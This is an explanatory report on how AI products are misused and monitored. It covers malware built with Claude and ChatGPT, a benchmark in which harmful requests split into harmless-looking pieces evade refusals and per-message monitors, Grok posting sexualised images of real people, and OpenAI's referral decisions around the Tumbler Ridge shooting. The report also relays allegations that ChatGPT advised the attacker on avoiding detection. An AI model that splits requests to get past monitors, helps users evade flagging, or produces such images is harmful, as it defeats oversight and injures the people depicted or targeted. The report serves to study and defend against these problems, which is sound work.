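Some people also use every route. A Russian-speaking malware developer in Anthropic's 2025 report used the Claude website, the API and Claude Code. An assessor who counts "product users" and "API users" separately would have to count this person in both groups. For cybercrime, assessors would do better to ask how much a tool can do unattended and whether setting it up requires any code.

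More automation doesn't guarantee success. In another of Talos's cases, a Brazilian Portuguese-speaking operator had an assistant build and run a program that tried about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked.

### How investigators found the users

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reported that the company had banned ChatGPT accounts whose users were developing malware, including programs that steal passwords. IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI had found no evidence that its models gave attackers new kinds of offensive capability.

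In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a shift from early experiments with AI to use on an industrial scale. Google also reported the first case it had identified of a criminal or spy using a zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw that has no fix yet, that it believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by discovering the exploit. Google's belief that AI helped write the exploit doesn't imply that Gemini was used.

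| Case | What the investigators could see | What led them to the users |
|---|---|---|
| Talos's study | Logs, instructions and tools on exposed machines | The criminals' own security mistakes |
| Ransomware seller | Use of Claude, and advertisements on criminal forums | Anthropic doesn't say |
| Extortion of 17 organisations | Claude Code's part in the break-ins | A search for threats by Anthropic's staff |
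| Russian-speaking malware developer | Use of the website, the API and Claude Code | Clio, Anthropic's automated tool for analysing conversations while protecting privacy |
| OpenAI's malware accounts | Use of ChatGPT, and a Telegram channel for criminals | Posts in the channel linked the accounts to criminal groups |
| Google's May 2026 report | Use of Gemini, and break-ins that its Mandiant division investigates for victims | Google's own research found the exploit before its wide use |

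Anthropic banned the ransomware seller's account and introduced new ways to detect people uploading, changing or generating malware. The new detection methods may catch the next seller, but the ban does nothing about kits already sold. In the case of the Russian-speaking developer, samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people check suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code, so reviewing the conversations the next day would have been too late.

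Anthropic has acted sooner at least once. North Korean hackers created four accounts, and Anthropic's automated systems banned two of them before anyone had typed a message. The hackers abandoned the other two. They had used internet addresses and domains that security companies had already linked to them. Novices committing their first crime have no such history, so a provider has to recognise them from what they do with their accounts.

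### Monitoring across an account's sessions

Criminals often spread a project over many sessions, so that no single session contains enough to look criminal. A classifier that checks messages one by one will miss much of this activity. The obvious remedy is to have the classifier assess the account's current and earlier sessions together.

Suppose a man asks on Monday how to list the devices on a network, on Wednesday how programs test passwords, and on Friday how antivirus software recognises a threat. Each question could come from a textbook. If he then asks for help with a list of other people's login details, the earlier questions make an innocent explanation less likely. Monitoring only the last request would give less reason for concern, and monitoring only Monday's would give none.

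*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of how well covert misuse works and how well monitors detect it. The test is called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. A "stateful" monitor keeps a record of what each user has done. The attacker in the test has a weak model without safeguards on his own computer, and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. He wants the strong model's help without triggering a refusal or getting caught.

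The benchmark defines the attacker's gain as

$$\Delta(T) = r_{attack}(T) - r_{weak}(T)$$

$T$ is a set of harmful tasks, $r_{attack}$ is the share the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and $r_{weak}$ is the share the weak model completes alone. This is a form of uplift that uses the weak model as the baseline instead of web search.

The measure is not very informative if the weak model can already do the tasks, or if the strong model would do them for anyone who asked. Brown and colleagues therefore generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept only those that several strong models answered the same way, that models with safety training refused, and that weak models usually got wrong. Only 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity, met these criteria.

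GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it nearly always refused. The most successful ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the work across separate requests raised it to 50.6%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 64.7% correctly without any attack, splitting the work was slightly less effective than the best jailbreak. The technique helped most against the model with the strictest refusals, which is a good reason not to judge a product's safety by its refusals alone.

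The questions are multiple-choice, so a guess is sometimes right. Also, 50 biology questions are limited evidence about cybercrime, and choosing the right answer is much easier than building and maintaining a program, as Talos's novices found.

Brown and colleagues found that monitors that looked at one input at a time were much worse at identifying attacks split into separate harmless-looking requests than at identifying jailbreaks. Many existing defences performed poorly. Monitors with a record of the user's past requests showed promise, but Brown and colleagues concluded that attackers still have a considerable advantage.

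The hardest part in practice may be telling criminals from security workers. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems, might ask all the questions in the example in one morning. A longer record gives a monitor more evidence of what someone is doing, but it doesn't establish whether the network's owner agreed to it. OpenAI tries to address this with its trusted access programme. Without something similar, the burden of stricter monitoring falls mostly on defenders. Cisco Talos calls this the "safety penalty" and gives the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. While Hugging Face was investigating a break-in in July 2026, its main AI service refused to analyse evidence.

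### Changing accounts, providers or models

A monitor that tracks users across sessions works only if it can link each person's sessions. Brown and colleagues assume that each user has a stable account, but acknowledge that attackers may switch between several. One Russian-speaking group used temporary email addresses to open ChatGPT accounts for single sessions, according to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a man in Bangladesh who produced fake news through 29 Claude accounts. Opening accounts takes patience but no programming skill, so novices can exploit this weakness too.

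Stolen accounts are a harder problem because the misuse is recorded under an innocent customer's name. The French-speaking activist used only other people's API keys for a month and mixed the requests with the owners' normal traffic. A less skilled person could try to buy access from a reseller, at some risk. One group advertised discounted access to Claude but gave buyers a different model, and its software stole their passwords.

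When someone switches between AI providers, each company sees only part of what they do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the people OpenAI bans increasingly seem to use several models for one project. Companies can warn one another about an account or an internet address, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish reports on misuse. But one of them has to recognise the misuse first, and a project spread over three companies may not look suspicious to any of them.

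When someone uses a downloaded model, there may be no provider to keep a record. A Spanish-speaking operator in Talos's study spent a long time trying to persuade a model to attack apps on the messaging service Telegram, then switched to one without safeguards. The new model worked quickly, and in at least one case the operator's agent copied an app's database of more than 1,300 users.

The same problem limits what the benchmark can show, because two of the models whose agreement decided the right answers, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, are downloadable. An attacker who could use either of them would have little need for GPT-5 on these questions, whether or not it was monitored. Brown and colleagues' main attacker has only Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model that runs on an ordinary computer. They found similar gains when they gave the attacker other open models, but the gains should shrink as the models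 people can run at home improve.

Monitoring by the large AI providers is most useful against unskilled criminals. Even some of the AI tools that criminals sell to one another depend on these providers. Security Affairs' *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks* describes Xanthorox, which its makers advertised as a private AI built for malware and fraudulent messages, but which ran on commercial and open-source tools. A provider that identified the account behind such a service could cut off part of the service for all its customers at once, including those who had never opened an account with the provider.

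## Sexualised images made with Grok

From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, its built-in AI chatbot, to undress people in photographs, mostly women and girls. They needed only an account, a picture of someone and a request a few words long. Grok then posted the finished picture publicly, so the user had nothing left to do. By contrast, the novices in Cisco Talos's study got working criminal tools from coding assistants but had trouble doing much with them.

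### What the product made easy

Shortly before the surge, Grok gained a feature that let users alter online pictures of real people with short requests such as "put her in a bikini", according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. Undressing apps had existed for years, but people had to find one, upload a photograph and decide where to send the result. On X, the photographs were already there, often posted by their subjects for friends or followers.

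Grok also answered in public. If a user made the request in reply to a woman's post, the altered picture appeared beneath it, where she and her followers were likely to see it. Other users could see the result and copy the request, which required no jailbreak.

The first two steps of Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse Chain are gaining a capability and doing harm with it. Grok's public replies combined these steps, so nobody could intervene between them. But X had more ways to intervene than most chatbot companies because it ran the network where the pictures appeared. It could have blocked a picture, shown it only to the person who requested it, or deleted it afterwards.

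The effects of these features are hard to separate. Reporters described Grok undressing women in public replies as early as May 2025, months before the surge, which suggests that public replies alone weren't enough to cause it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, links the surge to the new editing feature. But by then users were also imitating one another, and press coverage may have attracted more of them.

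### Estimates from samples

Three groups analysed samples of Grok's output on X, all using AI models to classify the images. The non-profit AI Forensics started from posts that mentioned Grok, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. The New York Times (2026) used one model to find images of women and another to find sexual ones, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH drew a random sample and extrapolated from it to the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

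| Study | Dates of the sample | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok | 53% with people in "minimal attire" |
| The New York Times | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images posted by Grok | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | About 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children |

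The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives both larger totals. The newspaper's figure is also an extrapolation, since it exceeds the number of images analysed. The two totals are compatible because CCDH counted men and children as well as women and covered two more days.

CCDH's sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, including 101 of children. With a random sample of this size, chance would shift the estimated total of 3 million sexualised images by only about 1% either way. The estimate for children is much less precise, with a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Each sampled image represents about 230 images, so misjudging the ages in ten would change the estimate for children by about 2,300.

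A larger uncertainty is consent. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the requests, and did not determine whether anyone had consented. Some of the pictures may show invented people or the users themselves, and one victim may appear in many. However, the estimate leaves out Grok's separate website and app, where Wired reported far more graphic material.

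Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok generated "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. This presents CCDH's estimate as a minimum and assumes that every sexualised image of a child met a legal definition that CCDH did not apply. Elon Musk, who owns X, said on 14 January that he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok. His statement doesn't contradict CCDH's finding, because an image can sexualise a child without nudity.

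Even allowing for these doubts, the problem is not small. If only a third of the images in CCDH's total showed real people who had not consented, that would still be a million images in 11 days. Marchal and colleagues' early survey counted press reports, and harassment was a small share of its cases, which shows how poorly such counts measure volume.

### What X restricted and what still worked

X first relied on the threat of punishment. In early January a spokesperson said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Such penalties may deter some people, but at CCDH's estimated rate of 190 sexualised images a minute, staff could hardly have reviewed each one before others saw it. The threat also applied only to illegal content, and countries have different laws on pictures of adults in swimwear.

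On 8 and 9 January, X limited Grok's public image replies to paying subscribers. This removed the most visible free way to alter photographs with Grok, but people who did not pay could still use an "Edit image" button on X, or the separate Grok website and app.

On 14 January, X announced that its users, including those who paid, could no longer use Grok to edit images to put real people in revealing clothing. Engadget noted reports that the separate Grok app still allowed this. On 26 January, CBS News reported that verified X users could also still make such images.

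Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, says Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, also restricted the separate service in January, blocking people from making or viewing images of real people in revealing clothing. If so, the CBS result suggests that the restriction came late or failed. By 19 March, only subscribers could generate images on the separate website and app. In June, Wired reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) mentions a Reuters finding that Grok made such images even when users told it that the subjects had not consented. It is hard to know which restrictions were in force without a date for that test.

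Some restrictions apply by region. Ofcom reported in October that SpaceXAI had stopped people with UK internet addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornography with the separate service's image generator. This fits Ofcom's stated purpose of keeping children in the UK from seeing pornography. It would do less to protect a British woman shown in a picture, because the user who makes the picture may be in another country.

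These tests show that the blocks could fail, but not how often they did. The large samples can't show this either, because they end at about the time X introduced its first limit. Measuring the effect of the limits would require a new random sample that uses the same definitions.

The failures are harder to excuse than failing to block a dangerous biology question, because a strict biology filter also blocks legitimate research. A rule against undressing real people only slightly inconveniences some legitimate users, such as a swimwear shop or someone editing their own holiday picture.

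### Payment as a safeguard

A fee makes users easier to trace and bans more expensive to get around. It also deters people who would do something on a whim only if it were free. This deterrent should be stronger for Grok's image editing than for the planned attacks in GAO's covert test, which included Grok. Someone preparing a bombing will probably pay for a month's subscription, but many of the people who joined a trend on X presumably would not.

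A fee doesn't change the images that paying users get, and the heaviest abusers may be the most willing to pay. Suppose 5% of abusers had made 40% of the images. If they all subscribed and everyone else stopped, the fee would stop 95% of the abusers but only 60% of the images. Nobody can tell from the January limit how large the real effect would be, because free users still had other ways to make them.

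Payment also changes the company's incentives. Grok's replies to free users included a link to subscribe and unlock the image features, so X was advertising a paid tool that people were using for abuse. If SpaceXAI also moderates paid accounts more lightly, as its comments to GAO suggest, an abuser who pays gets past the paywall and also faces weaker moderation. A fee is a poor substitute for a refusal that works, though it can support one by making repeated attempts more expensive.

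### Investigations in the UK and elsewhere

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties at issue, which include preventing people from seeing illegal intimate images, removing them quickly, and updating the risk assessment before any significant change to the service. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

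The case was still open at Ofcom's last update, on 14 October. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), investigators found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed the problem. Ofcom then set aside the duties to protect children from harmful content, without making findings on them, and focused on illegal content. It had not issued even a provisional finding against X nine months after calling the case a matter of the highest priority.

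Gaps in how the Act covers chatbots prevented Ofcom from investigating the creation of images on the separate Grok service. The law therefore treated the same picture differently depending on whether someone made it on X or in the Grok app. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation, according to the law firm CMS's briefing *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*

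The European Commission ordered X in January to preserve its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, as The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports. Later that month, the Commission announced an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. It had not decided the case by early December.

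| Place | Action | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Blocked Grok in January | All three had restored access by 1 February |
| France | Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February | Musk missed a hearing on 20 April, and prosecutors said the investigation would go on |
| Ireland | The data protection regulator opened an investigation in February | Police had 244 investigations of their own by 3 March |
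| Canada | The Privacy Commissioner investigated | Found in June that Grok had violated privacy law |
| United States | California's attorney general opened an investigation in January | Three teenagers and the city of Baltimore sued in March |

The temporary bans got the fastest response. Malaysia lifted its ban after X reported new safety measures, and the Philippines lifted its own after the company promised to remove certain tools. A country can block a service in days, while a fine needs evidence that will survive an appeal. But a ban also cuts off everyone who uses Grok for something else, and once it ends, the country has to trust the company's account of the changes unless someone tests them.

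### The EU ban on undressing systems

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban followed the outrage over Grok, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. Ta Nea's *Εφαρμογές «γυμνοποίησης»* (2026) explains that it covers realistic images, video and audio that show identifiable people naked or in sexual acts. The ban applies both to a system's provider and to people who use the system for this purpose.

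A general chatbot can still edit photographs if it has adequate technical safeguards against such material. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission's guidelines on how the ban applies are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies must comply without final guidance on which safeguards are adequate.

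The ban may not cover much of what people did with Grok, because many asked for women in bikinis or underwear rather than naked. Unless the authorities read the rules broadly, X's promise in January to block revealing clothing went further than the ban requires. Canadian legislators addressed this problem in April by amending a criminal bill to cover "nearly nude" images. They voted down a wider proposal that would have added pictures of people in transparent swimwear or with blood and bruises.

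Enforcement against dedicated undressing sites has barely begun. Nine of the ten most popular were still available in the EU a day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge the ban, but some operators may have no office or assets in Europe that a regulator could reach. The Commission has therefore also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading through their app stores, search results and social networks.

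Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or should instead have enforced the Digital Services Act against X. Her doubt is well founded for X, which already had to assess and reduce its platform's risks. The new ban adds more for undressing sites, most of which are presumably too small to count as very large platforms. It also lets an authority act on how a system works before anyone has shared a picture.

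### Why a test for catastrophe would miss this

An assessor looking for catastrophic misuse would have had little reason to flag Grok's image editing. Anthropic's and OpenAI's strictest thresholds concern weapons and severe cyberattacks, and no single altered photograph comes near that harm. The harm comes from the number of victims and what each goes through, which an estimate of expected deaths does not measure.

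Uplift is also a misleading measure here. People could already use dedicated apps to undress someone in a photograph, so a trial comparing Grok users with app users might have found that both groups did equally well. Yet an analysis of 24 hours in early January found that Grok was making about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, 84 times as many as the five largest deepfake websites combined. Grok affected how many people made such pictures and how many others saw them, and a trial can't measure either when it gives every participant a tool and tells them to use it.

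Clymer and colleagues' formula would not have helped either, because it relies on attackers giving up before they succeed. Users on X made millions of requests, and a user could succeed in seconds. Red-teaming would have added little, since Grok often didn't refuse.

Testing the model by itself also does not show who will see the image. The same model accessed through a developer API would produce the same picture but not post it under the victim's photograph. An assessor therefore has to examine the whole product, and do so again when a feature changes, even if the model stays the same.

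### Keeping the two kinds of assessment apart

These differences are a good reason to assess everyday abuse separately from catastrophic misuse. A company can sample the images its product generates each week and measure how many break its rules, how many people appear in them and how long the images stay online. It has no such record for biological attacks, so it must rely on expert estimates and indirect tests. If it combined both risks in a single score, the result would depend mostly on how many altered photographs it considered as bad as one death, which it could not determine by testing.

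Separate assessments also help ensure that some staff work on the less dramatic harm. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small would have little time to deal with bikini pictures if it also had to prevent major harms.

The main objection is that separate assessments of a platform and an AI model can both miss the risks of combining them. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act never assessed Grok, although it was part of the platform and could generate images. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An assessment of the model alone would have left out the social network.

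A company can avoid this by making one team responsible for each feature before its release. For a tool that posts pictures on X, that should be the team that assesses X. The UK duty to update a risk assessment before a significant change already supports this approach. Ofcom's investigation covers how X assessed the risk of illegal content, so its decision could establish whether adding an image editor to a social network counts as a significant change.

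## A banned ChatGPT account and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over violent content eight months earlier but had not told the police. Unlike the pictures Grok posted publicly on X, what she typed was visible only to OpenAI, and its staff had to judge what she might do offline.

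### The decision in June 2025

OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and staff then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described these steps in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, about two weeks after the shooting. She wrote that OpenAI banned the account but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" it required before referring an account to the police.

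The user had described scenarios involving gun violence, and some staff debated whether to notify the police before company leaders decided against it, according to Mother Jones (2026). British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the staff who reviewed the conversations had concluded that the user posed a credible risk and had recommended a referral, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

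In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI said it was cautious about reporting users because unannounced police visits can cause distress and reporting raises privacy concerns. These concerns are real, particularly for a user who was 17 at the time.

Much depended on the word "imminent", which suits an emergency, when officers may have to go to a house that night, but excludes someone who is serious about an attack and still months away from it. US prosecutors have charged a man in Washington state with conspiring in the shooting and allege that he and the attacker discussed preparations from November 2025, five months after the ban. OpenAI may therefore have been right that no attack was imminent in June, in which case the fault would lie more in the rule than in how staff applied it.

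### The second account

After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had used another ChatGPT account. O'Leary acknowledged that the company's existing system for recognising banned users who return had missed her. OpenAI passed the second account to the police. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that the company contacted them after the shooting, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

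British Columbia alleges that OpenAI held a name, an email address and IP addresses for both accounts. If so, the company could in principle have matched them. But a new email address takes minutes to create, many people share a name, and a family or school may share an IP address. If a company treated every shared name or IP address as a match, it would also ban relatives and strangers.

Monitoring also becomes less effective when a banned user opens a new account unnoticed. The worrying history stays with the old account, so the new one starts with a clean record, and the user knows from the ban that their activity was being monitored.

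OpenAI could instead have left the account open with tighter limits, as it now can with GPT-6 Astra's stricter setting for suspicious users. That would have preserved the record, though few people would want a company to keep serving someone it suspects of planning murder. Banning the user and referring them to the police avoids this dilemma, because the police can keep investigating after the company no longer can. OpenAI only banned the account, so it could no longer monitor her and nobody else took over.

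### Claims about ChatGPT's part in the attack

In September 2026, Mother Jones published what it described as conversations between the attacker and ChatGPT. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* reports the magazine's claims that the chatbot described how deadly a shotgun would be in a crowded classroom and advised her, through the second account, how to avoid being flagged again. The magazine also wrote that OpenAI had banned the original account over talk of attacking a well-known shopping mall. OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment on the article.

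In November, Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) described a new media report alleging that ChatGPT had also advised the attacker on assembling and using 3D-printed weapons accessories. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the article does not describe its sources. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI gave the conversations to the RCMP after the shooting. According to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says the company refused to show them to provincial officials.

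None of this establishes that ChatGPT contributed to the attack. Even if the quotations are genuine, someone would have to show that the answers changed what she did. They could have done so through uplift, by giving her a capability she otherwise lacked, but the effect of a shotgun at close range is widely known. The province also alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her violent ideas. Uplift trials can't test that claim because their volunteers don't want to hurt anyone.

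### Why most flagged users are harmless

Very few of OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users are planning to kill anyone, so even with a very good detector, only a tiny proportion of flagged users would be attackers.

Suppose that a chatbot has 500 million users, 100 of whom are planning a serious attack this year. An automated detector flags 90% of the attackers and only 0.1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, as are all the others in this example. The chance that a flagged user is an attacker is

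$$P(\text{attacker} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the share of users who are attackers (here 0.00002%), $s$ is the share of attackers the detector flags, and $f$ is the share of harmless users it flags by mistake. The detector flags 90 attackers and about 500,000 harmless people, so only one flagged user in about 5,600 is an attacker.

Catching all 100 attackers would barely improve that ratio. Cutting the false alarms to a tenth would help much more, but it would still leave 50,000 harmless people, or more than 550 for each attacker. The harmless group might include crime novelists, students writing about Columbine, players of violent games and people who are angry but will never act on it.

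Companies therefore have people review the accounts a detector flags before reporting any to the police. At ten minutes per account, reviewing all 500,000 would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about 46 people. A large company can afford that, but it is harder to decide which accounts the reviewers should report to the police.

### Where to set the threshold

The example continues with three possible rules for referring a flagged user to the police. The missed attackers include the ten the detector never flagged.

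| Rule for referral | Attackers reported | Harmless people reported | Attackers missed | Share of reports that concern an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A credible and imminent plan | 18 | 50 | 82 | 1 in 4 |
| Serious intent, even without a stated target, weapon or date | 54 | 5,000 | 46 | 1 in 94 |
| Any violent content that worries a reviewer | 81 | 100,000 | 19 | 1 in 1,200 |

Dropping the requirement of an imminent plan catches 36 more attackers, with about 138 extra false reports for each. Reporting all worrying content catches another 27, with about 3,500 extra false reports for each. A reasonable person could accept the false reports under the middle rule but not under the loosest one. The real ratios might be much better or worse. If there were only ten attackers instead of 100, the middle rule would produce about 930 reports for each attacker it caught.

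The police can check a report against what they already know before deciding whether to send officers. Suppose they have records of earlier violence or access to guns for 70% of the attackers and 5% of the harmless people. Under the middle rule, that check would leave about 38 attackers and 250 harmless people, so roughly one in eight of those left would be an attacker. But it would also concentrate suspicion on people with guns at home or a history of contact with the police.

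The police had information that OpenAI presumably lacked. They had removed guns from the home and later returned them, and they knew about the attacker's mental health problems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*. A relative has said the guns were returned about a month before the attack. If OpenAI had referred the account to the police in June 2025, the referral might have been on file when they considered returning the guns. It is unclear whether that would have mattered, because accounts of the main weapon conflict. The police said soon after the shooting that they had never seized it, but a later court filing alleges that they had returned it.

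The small number of attackers is a strong argument against reporting every flag, but a much weaker defence of OpenAI's decision not to report this account. A detector had flagged it, people had reviewed it, and staff had been worried enough to debate calling the police. Those steps should have screened out most harmless users. Still, one terrible outcome can't show that the threshold for referral was wrong. To judge the threshold, outsiders would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI banned without a referral, and what became of their owners.

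### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since moved toward the middle rule. Its staff can now refer a case even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack, and specialists in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025 under the new rules.

She also wrote that the company had begun work on these criteria with experts several months before her letter, so some of the change probably came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. That would have taken far less work than searching all users again, because staff had already reviewed those accounts. OpenAI has now undertaken a review of past cases, according to a statement from Solomon's office that Narcity quotes.

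O'Leary promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the thresholds in the automated systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, DW reports. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Solomon's office says it is too early to tell whether the changes are enough, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute is reviewing the company's practices.

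OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) also described alternatives to calling the police. Parents with an account linked to a teenager's may get an alert about signs of acute distress, and OpenAI planned to let adults name a trusted contact who could receive one. Such an alert is less intrusive than a police visit and may be better for someone in crisis, but it is a poor response to a planned attack when the recipient could be one of the victims, as the attacker's mother was in Tumbler Ridge.

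### Requests for poisons and biological weapons

A Wall Street Journal investigation published on 25 July 2026 raised the same issue for a different kind of attack. Since the previous summer, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Some got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high school biology students could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. It was not legally required to report the incidents to the authorities, and it reported none of them.

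CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) describes the answers as detailed and workable. But instructions that a student can follow on paper may still fail in a laboratory, as most novices' attempts did in the trial by Hong and colleagues. "Poisons" is also a broad word that could mean a toxin that takes a specialist to produce or a product found in a garden shed, so readers can learn little about either poisons or biological weapons from a total that combines them.

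The report counts against OpenAI's test results for GPT-5, in which the monitors blocked nearly everything dangerous that got past the model's training. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, and executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often because this could obstruct health researchers. According to the Journal, OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025. OpenAI didn't explain the change in its documentation until March 2026, so it may have acted on the decision months before telling the public.

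Most of these users probably meant no harm. A question about a poison can come from a mystery writer or a worried parent, and the Journal's count includes people who only asked questions. But limited police capacity is a poor reason for making no reports, since there were only hundreds of users over about a year and investigators in many countries could have shared the work. OpenAI has said it may notify the police in extreme cases of biological misuse. Either it found no such case among these users, or it defined "extreme" very narrowly.

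### Whether the law should require referrals

British Columbia sued OpenAI in a US federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026, alleging negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". The province argues that one phone call to the police could have prevented the attack. Tom's Hardware counts 37 other US lawsuits over the shooting. It also notes that OpenAI's privacy policy for Canadian users already let the company share their data with the authorities to protect the public. The policy therefore allowed OpenAI to make a referral but left the decision to the company.

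That discretion is the best argument for a legal duty. A company has reasons not to report its customers, who may leave if they think it is watching them, and outsiders can't check how it weighs those reasons against the danger. Tracy Vaillancourt, a University of Ottawa professor who studies youth violence, called OpenAI's decision "a missed opportunity" but recognised the difficulty of protecting privacy, according to The Straits Times.

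Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned in the same article against letting AI companies become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor or a friend. If they expect to be reported to the police, some who have violent thoughts may stop talking about them, and ChatGPT would then be unable to direct them to help.

In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, Bruno (2026) opposes requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation, because that would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. He objects equally to a private reporting threshold that nobody can examine. He also cautions against assuming that the chatbot caused the attack or that one report would certainly have prevented it.

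If a legal duty to refer users punished companies for missing attackers but never for false reports, companies would protect themselves by choosing something like the loosest rule in the table. A narrower duty seems better, requiring a company to refer a user once its trained reviewers conclude that the person is seriously dangerous, whether or not an attack is imminent. A regulator could review a sample of bans, including some that led to referrals and some that did not, and require changes if the company was reporting too little or too much.

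Any duty to report users to the police would be harder to apply when the user reaches the model through another company's app. OpenAI may see only a scrambled code for that user, so it could block the code but could not tell the police who the user is. The app's developer might know the user's name but never read the conversation. Both companies would then have to work together on a referral, and the developer would have to keep enough information to match the code to a person.

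### Identity checks

A company that checked every user's identity could ban a person, not just an account, and could give the police a reliable name. In this case, a check might have stopped the attacker from opening a second account, although she could still have borrowed someone else's or moved to another chatbot.

The burden would fall on hundreds of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Some have no suitable documents. Others ask about an illness, an abusive partner or their sexuality because they feel anonymous, and the theft of a database linking their names to those conversations could seriously harm them.

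Checking only suspicious users would be less intrusive than checking everyone, and OpenAI already reserves the right to ask some API developers for identity details. But a banned user's new account doesn't look suspicious until the company has linked it to the old one or seen more worrying messages. An identity check at that point could still help the company confirm a possible match without banning an innocent relative. Identity checks are therefore more useful as a follow-up to detection than as a requirement for every chatbot user. The case for checking everyone is much stronger for specialised capabilities, such as the cyber models OpenAI offers to vetted defenders, because far fewer people need access.

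### Canada's Bill C-34

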